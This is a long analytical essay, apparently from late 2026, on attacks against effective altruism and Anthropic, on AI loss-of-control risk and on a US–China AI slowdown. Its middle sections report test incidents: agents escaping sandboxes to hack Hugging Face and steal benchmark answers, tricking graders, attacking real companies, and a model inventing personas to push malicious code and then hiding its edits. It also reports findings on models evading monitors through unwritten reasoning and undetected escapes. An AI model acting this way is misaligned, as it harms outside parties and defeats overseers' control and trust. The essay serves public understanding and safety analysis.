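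The adviser describes effective altruism as a cultish fringe that "built the AI-doom pipeline". According to the adviser, the movement prefers "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and may soon prefer machines to Americans. Some members do work on whether shrimp can suffer. The adviser lists Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network, and mentions that her husband used to run a philanthropy that funds AI safety. The adviser calls these connections "The Anthropic knot".

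Much of the rest is guilt by association. The adviser brings up abortion, veganism and legal protection for "digital minds" without directly connecting any of them to Amodei, and mentions Bankman-Fried without connecting him to those issues. Even a complete account of who knows whom would not show whether the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI are building can escape control, which is what a president most needs to know. The memo seems to have had limited influence on Trump, since he had dinner with Amodei three days after Axios reported on the memo.

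### A better version of the allies' case

A more serious argument behind the memo is that a few donors pay for much of the independent work on AI danger. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates that Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, and that all the other funders it lists gave roughly $150 million combined. These figures are partly guesses, and they exclude governments' and AI companies' own spending. Still, Coefficient evidently dominates the field outside the labs.

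That organisation has also helped to decide who works in the field. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS has grown from five fellows in its first cohort to around 100 scholars at a time, and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full time on AI safety and security. Coefficient writes that alumni make up "a meaningful portion" of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. The same donors may have helped to train a lab's safety researcher, the government official who tests the lab's models and the analyst who interprets the results for reporters.

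Some of these donors openly want the government to restrict AI. Tallinn's fund lists speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among his priorities. He and Moskovitz were also early investors in Anthropic. A suspicious reader could conclude that they fund advocacy for rules while owning part of the company best placed to operate under them. Donations may soon grow much larger. Employees of AI companies have pledged shares to charity, and Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) predicted that these shares would provide well over $100 billion once the biggest companies went public. Anthropic has since gone public.

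The allies also object to the movement's values, and *Misanthropic Altruism* makes this argument better than the memo does. It argues that people naturally love their own daughter more than a stranger on the other side of the world, and are right to, because obligations grow out of particular lives and places. Effective altruists, it says, regard that preference as a defect and give every sentient being an equal claim. They are unusual in other ways too. In a 2024 survey by the movement's own forum, 70 percent of respondents leaned left, about 69 percent were men, and the average age was 32. A voter who wants the government to put Americans first has reason to ask why such a group should have so much influence over the government.

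### How well the case holds up

The claim about funding is largely true, and Coefficient makes it too. Its chief executive says it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security", starting in 2015. "Pipeline" is a hostile word for much the same achievement. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, did not deny the scale of its grants but defended them, telling *Fortune* that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise.

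Sacks went further and claimed that this money had created the public's distrust, but his evidence is poor. The billion dollars covers research as well as publicity, and most of the research never reaches the public. Coefficient spent $157 million on technical AI safety alone in 2025, more than three times as much as the year before. The polling gap between China and America proves little, because the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told *Fortune* in reply to Sacks that people mostly worried about cheating, bias and their jobs, none of which the billionaires talk about.

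Adelstein's point is now weaker. In a *Politico* poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, which is the risk the donors have been paying people to study. But the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's warning are more likely than a decade of grants to have caused a sudden rise in alarm. Nolan and Forlini suggest that hostility to AI grew after the administration began its campaign. If it did, the campaign failed to achieve its aim, although one poll cannot show that the campaign increased the hostility.

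The money did not always buy loyalty, either. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and by 2026 OpenAI was among the backers of the super PACs attacking "doomers". Anyone who claims that effective altruist donors direct the alarm about AI also has to explain why Ted Cruz and Elon Musk share it. Weiss-Blatt calls the network top-down, but her map shows hundreds of universities, charities and blogs that use similar language, which they could do without coordinating.

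Opponents of regulation have an organised network too. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers on X have probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers", mostly without disclosing it. One post named Build American AI as its sponsor, a group with links to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Model Republic inferred most of the payments, and it belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies. Even so, if undisclosed funding is a reason to distrust a message, that applies to some of the messages against AI safety too.

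The argument about values is stronger when applied to foreign aid or animal farming than to AI. A person can want inspectors inside AI labs out of concern for her own children, without caring about shrimp welfare or the distant future. More than two thirds of Americans worry about how fast AI is developing, according to a poll that Singer cites. They might still reject a slowdown that hurt their pensions, but on this issue the movement seems closer to public opinion than the administration is.

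### Anthropic and effective altruism

Anthropic does have close ties to effective altruism, as the memo said. Scribner reports that Vox Media calls the company's outlook "heavily informed" by the movement, and that *Time* found deep connections to it among the company's early staff and funders. Anthropic's investors included Moskovitz, Tallinn and FTX.

Anthropic is linked to effective altruism partly through family. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator central to the movement, in 2007. He later led Open Philanthropy and has since joined Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela and shared a house with Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation. This was an obvious conflict of interest. The disclosure also shows that Dario had ties to the movement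 long before Anthropic existed.

Anthropic's leaders reject the effective altruist label. "I don't identify with that terminology," Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps to shape Claude's character, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has said in interviews that he is not a member of the movement. These statements about identity may well be sincere, but they do not contradict the record of friendships, investments and hiring. Since Bankman-Fried's conviction, companies have had good commercial reasons to avoid the name. Anthropic would be more convincing if it acknowledged the movement's influence and explained where it disagrees.

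The claim that Amodei helped to found the movement is weaker. Ord and MacAskill started it at Oxford, inspired by Singer's writing, and GiveWell was an American forerunner. Amodei was a scientist in the United States who began working on AI in about 2014. Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of the movement, calls him "among the very first EAs", and the 2017 disclosure is consistent with his being close to it early on. But that makes him an early sympathiser, not a founder. "Founder" describes his brother-in-law much better. The adviser's phrase "built the network" is more accurate if it refers to later years, because Anthropic became one of the main places where people with these concerns work and grow rich.

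### Replies from the movement and from its critics on the left

Singer, who helped to launch the movement, answered the Pentagon's post on 20 October. He said that tens of thousands of donors have followed GiveWell's advice and directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. He contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he blames for hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. This is a strong reply to the charge that effective altruists are a pointless cult, but it is irrelevant to whether they are right about AI.

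Elsewhere in the piece, Singer says he is not a "doomer" and expects that AI can go well, but he argues that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not follow people's wishes, and that the summer's hacks have proved them right. The hacks support that general warning but fall far short of confirming the prediction that AI will kill everyone. Singer also credits effective altruists with having "inspired" the AI companies' leaders to call for a slowdown. He meant this as praise, but in saying it he concedes much of what the memo alleged about the movement's influence.

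Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who attended one of the movement's conferences in 2017, complained that the public was judging it by its loudest minority. Many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone, and most of them were keeping quiet during the attacks (Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*). Funding figures complicate her defence, however, because they show that the movement's largest funder has made AI its biggest concern.

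Writers on the left disliked both sides. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, called the administration's story a conspiracy theory that had long circulated on the American right, but also attacked effective altruism for excesses he considered far worse than gloom about AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that the Silicon Valley elite embraced effective altruism because it justified their hoarding of wealth. One Democratic donor with money in an AI company also told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

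Jacobin argues that the movement's money has helped to push AI forward, whereas Sacks thinks it is holding AI back. According to Jacobin, several lines of safety research also made the models more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Jacobin also doubts that AI safety still meets effective altruists' own criteria for funding, which are that a problem be important, neglected and tractable. It doubts that the field is neglected when a company known for it is worth more than a trillion dollars. It also doubts that the problem is tractable, although Coefficient's chief executive wrote in March 2026 that better models had made some safety research more tractable. Both Sacks and Jacobin can point to the $30 million given to OpenAI, which was building the technology its donors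 feared.

### What funding can show about a warning

Funding matters most when a claim rests on how many people agree with it. If donors pay only researchers who already consider AI dangerous, and a training programme attracts mainly people who want to work on that danger, its graduates will tend to call AI dangerous whether it is or not. A hundred of their signatures on an open letter are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. The same caution applies to Huang and to Sacks, who is a venture capitalist. It applies most strongly to personal estimates such as Evan Hubinger's, because readers have little to support the figure beyond the judgment of the person who gave it.

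Adelstein said the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". A grant may explain why a researcher looked for a failure in an AI model, but someone without such a grant can repeat the experiment and see whether the failure occurs. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which was against OpenAI's commercial interests, and effective altruists did not have to persuade anyone that it had happened.

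## Whether the danger Trump called a hoax is real

When Trump called the danger a hoax, he dismissed three claims that need different kinds of evidence. People who warn about AI say that AI agents have already acted against their makers' wishes. They think such behaviour could grow until humans lose control of AI, and some of them, including Amodei, think serious harm could come within months or a few years. The better-informed sceptics mostly accept that the agents misbehaved but dispute the other two claims.

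### What AI agents did in 2026

In July OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and had tried to seal the agents off from the internet. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran code on 41 of its server workers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report on what went wrong.

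The agents were trying to cheat. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their exercises and went to get them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. The test has 898 exercises, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI found that the models involved had cheated during training and had sometimes been rewarded for it, which strengthened the habit. Agents also tampered with their own outputs to convince the automated grader that they had worked honestly, although OpenAI saw little sign that they tried to fool people.

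OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. In May, one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but the staff decided that the test could continue. A week later the agents overloaded an internal system and it failed. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. It did not detect the new activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

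OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases on 30 July, and the company found a fourth in August. An outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but the connection was open by mistake.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
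- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software comes. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after trying and failing to abort its task.

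In July Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up, which had left the models with an open connection to the internet. The models seemed to believe that they were in a simulation, so the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It corrected itself in September, after its researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 incident and varied the evidence shown to the model. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that its models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards interpretations that let them continue. It found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond winning the exercise.

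Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN covered Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Because this has happened at more than one company, it is hard to blame on one company's culture or one careless contractor.

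The clearest case of a model deceiving people came in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models. In late July AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access as it normally did. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

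AISI accepted part of the blame, because faulty instructions in some runs made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions, and nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model's written reasoning concluded that GitHub, the site that hosts the project, was probably real, but then treated the developers as part of the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

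*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often attacked even when it told the researchers, on being asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the worst. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe overreach and dishonesty.

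OpenAI's agents conspired to deceive automated graders, not people. Mythos 5 deceived people, mostly on its own, although later agents in the British test found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left for them. ABC News conflated the two cases in September when it wrote that the summer's hacks had shown that AI agents can conspire to deceive humans.

This evidence establishes that AI agents have repeatedly acted against their makers' wishes. The agents ran on models from several companies, and the harm they caused was small.

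### Whether such behaviour could grow into loss of control

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all concluded that the agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks. None found an agent that wanted power or freedom for its own sake. Amodei's worry does not depend on such a motive, because an agent that pursues an ordinary task recklessly could do great damage if it were much more capable and people failed to notice in time.

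Whether people would notice depends largely on monitoring. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another by checking its actions and reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

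A monitor cannot read reasoning that a model never writes down, so AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without showing any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use.

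AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which companies test AI, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The 45 percent figure is still the right one for judging the monitor, because a monitor is meant to catch models that do not refuse. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

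Reading a model's reasoning does not always help either. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads this reasoning on records of its own incidents, and the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the labs quickly locked down their test environments after the summer, but the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with the models.

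There is some evidence that better training helps. In an Anthropic exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But in Anthropic's simulated replay of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in real ones. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they realise they are being tested. Not every company has improved. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

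### How soon it could happen

In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models from human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that models are rewarded in training for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. OpenAI had found this behavior in the models that attacked Hugging Face. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Forbes Australia reported both warnings in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). The reasoning is sound within limits, but cheating on tests falls far short of taking over, and one listener could take Christiano's "high" to mean 10 percent while another takes it to mean 60.

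Surveys of researchers cover more people and show less alarm. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5 percent, with no three-year deadline. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts. He found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Many of the experts therefore judged the danger without knowing one of the main arguments for it. Both surveys predate the events of 2026,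 which may have changed people's minds in either direction.

### The sceptics' case

The sceptics have a good explanation of what happened in the summer. They say people ordered AI models to hack, removed the safeguards and failed to contain them. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, called the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story". His *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* draws the same lesson from Anthropic's first disclosure and argues that the security basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Anthropic's models did get into companies through weak passwords and other elementary faults, and a careful human reviewer was enough to defeat Mythos 5 in the British test. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* concludes that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own but are easy to set up to attack.

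The companies' own findings support this view. OpenAI found that giving its models the instructions and software used in its public products could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside their task more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The summer's hacks are therefore poor evidence about the products most people use.

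Jensen Huang and David Sacks object more broadly. Huang calls predictions of the end of the world unscientific, and nobody can test a forecast of extinction in advance. Sacks's retort that Amodei and Altman were free to slow down is also fair, since a company that expected disaster would be unlikely to wait for its competitors. Both men can accept that the incidents happened and still argue that engineers have seen each of these faults before, that the companies found and fixed them within weeks, and that other dangerous technologies became safer in the same way.

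Commercial interest cannot explain all of this scepticism. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the companies, shares it. China's Foreign Ministry also dismissed fears of an existential crisis as "fear-mongering" in the same week as Trump, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026).

The weak point in the sceptics' case is that companies have to run their models without the usual safeguards to build and test them. All of these incidents happened in that setting, and AISI now warns that capable agents may do harm inside a lab before the public can use them. Better security would have stopped Anthropic's models, which used access that had been left open, but it might not have stopped OpenAI's, which found faults that nobody had known about. The comparison with other technologies also holds only if people keep noticing the faults in time, which AISI's December results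 give reason to doubt.

Whether such behaviour could grow into loss of control is therefore still a matter of judgement, but there is enough evidence that it could for "hoax" to be the wrong word. Researchers can measure whether monitors are failing and whether newer models are less reckless, and the results could reasonably make someone more or less worried. The timing is far more uncertain, because no experiment shows how far today's failures are from a takeover, and someone can think Christiano's three years much too short without ignoring any finding.

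### The charge that the companies profit from fear

In *Security expert*, a Washington Examiner column published on 1 July, Crilly (2026) reported one expert's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI were "pure hype" and that the company wanted to look like the only AI developer people could trust. Four weeks later, when Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* mocked the announcement as a boast: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3."

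This is partly true. In its July post, Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment while its own had used an open connection, and twice stressed that its newest model had stopped by itself. This account flattered Anthropic, which later admitted that the model might just have been lucky, because it usually kept attacking when researchers reran the incident. Anthropic also cites the incidents as a reason to pace AI development, a policy it was already promoting. The hacks helped the case for regulation. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and cited the attack as an example.

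Critics could show that the companies invented or exaggerated the danger by producing internal messages in which executives laughed at the risk, an outside investigation that found the incidents milder than the companies had described, or a draft law written by the companies that burdened small competitors and spared large ones. A motive alone is not enough, and no such evidence has come to light so far. Jacob Coxon and several of his colleagues said that senior staff were more worried in private than in public, the opposite of what one would expect if the companies were exaggerating. An outside check may be coming, because Anthropic has given METR access to its records and allowed Anthropic employees to share confidential information.

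Some of the evidence also came from people with no product to promote. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. AISI found the misconduct in its own test and published an account that embarrassed the institute as well as Anthropic. The expert in the Washington Examiner had called the warnings hype before any of this was public.

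Anthropic's correction in September is hard to explain as marketing. While preparing to sell shares, the company replaced a more comfortable explanation, that a contractor's mistake had misled its models, with the explanation that the models had been reckless. Danger may make a product look powerful, but businesses want AI agents that stay within their instructions, and Anthropic had just told its customers that its best model sometimes went beyond them.

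Amodei's forecast is more open to suspicion than the incidents because it depends partly on how much Anthropic's models are speeding up the company's research, which outsiders cannot easily check.

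## Whether slowing down would give China the lead

A person who accepts that AI could escape human control may still oppose an American slowdown because of China. Trump argued this way to reporters in Ireland and again in his posts. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, defended him, while granting that few people would call Trump a technologist. Trump never set out the whole argument, but it has four steps:

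1. The United States leads China in AI.
2. The country that leads in AI will win, in business and in war.
3. China will not slow down.
4. An American slowdown would therefore give China the lead.

### Where Trump and Amodei agree

Amodei accepts the first two steps. In January he called China "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and the country most likely to overtake it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In his September essay he agreed with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He thought Chinese projects would run loss-of-control risks that American companies were "carefully preventing", but that if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

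Amodei even accepts part of the fourth step. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites his rule that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, since slowing more could let China pull ahead. Trump speaks as if any slowdown would lose the race, whereas Amodei thinks America can give up some of its lead to work on safety.

Amodei also wants to increase America's lead. He asked Washington to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, from reaching China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted action against chip smugglers and against Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. He wants a crackdown on distillation too, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. He believes these measures would "widen America's lead significantly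 over the next 3-5 years", aّpassage that *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes with disapproval.

Amodei and Altman disagree with Trump most clearly on the third step, because both think China might agree to slow down, though neither has shown that it would. Amodei wants the two countries to adopt a "speed limit" and, at a minimum, to promise not to develop biological weapons with AI. Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

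### How far ahead the United States is

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that China was roughly six months behind in frontier AI, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. A gap in months normally means the time between an American model reaching some level of ability and the first Chinese model matching it. His estimate was an expert's judgement rather than a test result, and he runs one of the companies that are ahead. The estimate was also eight months old by the time of Amodei's essay.

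Some people thought the gap was closing. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told CNBC that China could catch up as soon as this year. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that the gap was shrinking and that Amodei was trying to "hang on to a vanishing market lead". In early December, the strongest public models were still American and the best Chinese ones were some months behind. Six months is therefore a reasonable working estimate, but the true gap could easily be a few months more or less. It may well be more, because American labs keep some of their best models to themselves, as they did with one of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July.

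America's lead in hardware is much larger. The Decoder reports an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, will supply only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from the assumption that America has ten times as much computing power as China. The gap between the countries is smaller than the gap between the two manufacturers because Chinese companies also use chips from other suppliers, including Nvidia. Bauschard notes that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, but the number of data centres is a poor guide to their computing power. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that no other country was close in either data centres or chip production.

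A six-month lead may seem small for ten times the computing power. The Huawei estimate comes from a policy paper in which Anthropic called computing power "the most important ingredient" in frontier AI. The company says Chinese labs stay close partly by smuggling chips and renting American ones in foreign data centres. If so, they would fall further behind once the government closed those routes, which would benefit Anthropic by holding back its competitors. Chinese researchers may also have learned to get more out of limited computing power, in which case tighter controls would achieve less than Amodei hopes.

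### How long a slowdown could last

If American companies halved their pace of progress while China kept its own, a six-month American lead would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after a year. This assumes that both countries now advance at the same pace.

More generally, the number of months until the gap closes is the size of the gap divided by the difference between the two countries' paces, where today's pace is 1. The last column of the table shows the delay America has gained by then, which is how much later its AI reaches a given level than it would have at full pace.

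| American pace | Chinese pace | Months until a six-month gap closes | Months of delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a complete halt) | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 24 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 48 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | never | no limit |

If China continues at full pace, America gains six months of delay however gently or sharply it slows down. This puts Amodei's rule in numbers and shows a difficulty in his plan, because he hopes for "an extra year or two", which is two to four times the lead. American companies working at half pace could gain a year only if China slowed to three quarters of its present pace, and two years only if it slowed to five eighths. A three-month lead would halve all the figures in the last two columns, and a twelve-month lead would double them.

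The answer therefore depends on China's pace as much as on the size of the gap. Amodei expects export controls to reduce that pace. *America First* suggests that foreign labs may also rely so heavily on American releases that they would slow down too if those releases came less often. In that case, an American slowdown might work almost as well as a global one. The paper acknowledges that this is speculation, and testing it would require measuring how much each new foreign model depends on American ones.

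China's pace could also rise, especially if its models became good enough to speed up its research. The assumption of a steady pace is the weakest part of the example, because Amodei called for a slowdown partly because AI had begun to accelerate its own development. During such an acceleration, a six-month gap between models could mean a much larger difference in capability than it did in January.

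Still, the example shows that Trump's conclusion is wrong for small slowdowns. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates want would reduce America's advantage by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If American progress were 2 percent slower, a six-month gap would take 25 years to close. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model by six weeks would shorten the lead by two or three days, according to the estimate Lifland published. The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed would shorten it by two to five months, according to the same group's estimates. America would still be ahead after that if the gap is six months, but perhaps not if it is three.

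Trump is right that a long slowdown by America alone would give China the lead. Lifland agrees, though he wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. His group wants America to pause and negotiate first. If China insisted on racing, America would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Even Pause AI, which campaigns for a complete halt, mainly wants a treaty that China would sign too.

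If China caught up, America would not necessarily lose the lead for good, because its companies would still have far more chips and could speed up again. But if AI is building its own successors by then, a short lead might be enough for one country to pull away.

### What a lead would decide

Trump's slogan that "whoever wins AI, wins" does not specify what winning AI means. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he questions what it means to lead. America might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. One country might release the best model in September and lose first place in October. A country that wanted to dominate others with drones would also need minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units. Bauschard thinks the important advantage is a specific ability that the other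 side cannot counter, such as launching cyberattacks that it cannot detect or recover from.

This answers Trump's slogan well but Amodei less well, because one better model might create that kind of advantage in hacking. China's minister of state security had named Anthropic's Mythos as a threat for this reason.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape control and then assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. The accusation is not quite fair, because the first danger Amodei mentioned was that Chinese projects would lose control of their AI. But Amodei was generous to his own industry when he wrote, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, that American companies were "carefully preventing" such accidents.

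Racing also has dangers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* rejects the idea that the first country to reach something like artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can) wins everything. If China's leaders believed that idea, they might act before America could reach that point. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, that Beijing could move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development. The warning is speculative, but it counts against both Amodei's wish to widen America's lead and Trump's wish to keep it.

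America can also lose ground to China without slowing down. When the Commerce Department's June directive cut off access to Mythos and Fable, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option". Leicht expected some foreign customers to find Chinese models an attractive backup, especially ones they could download and run themselves.

### How China responded

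China's state press attacked Amodei's essay at once. The *Global Times*, a state-backed newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was "to attempt to curb China’s AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026). On 14 September, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering" would only hamper efforts to govern AI globally. Trump had written the same day that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, but both Chinese responses were critical.

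Their hostility does not prove that China would refuse every slowdown. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that the ministry objected to Amodei's call for continued limits on chip sales. He had asked for China's cooperation and for measures to hold China back in the same essay, so it is hard to tell how Beijing would have answered a request for cooperation alone.

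Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, saw a contradiction in Amodei's position. He told the *Global Times* that Amodei admits global pacing would need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and widen America's lead. In November, Amodei again proposed coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Rivals have negotiated while competing before, as Amodei implied by comparing the situation to the Cold War, but China would have to agree to slow down while behind.

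In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently behind. He thinks the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" as a bargaining chip to get a mutual deal. Salib shares Xiang's view of the problem but would apply more pressure to solve it. The threat might get China to negotiate, or it might convince China's leaders that the *Global Times* was right about containment.

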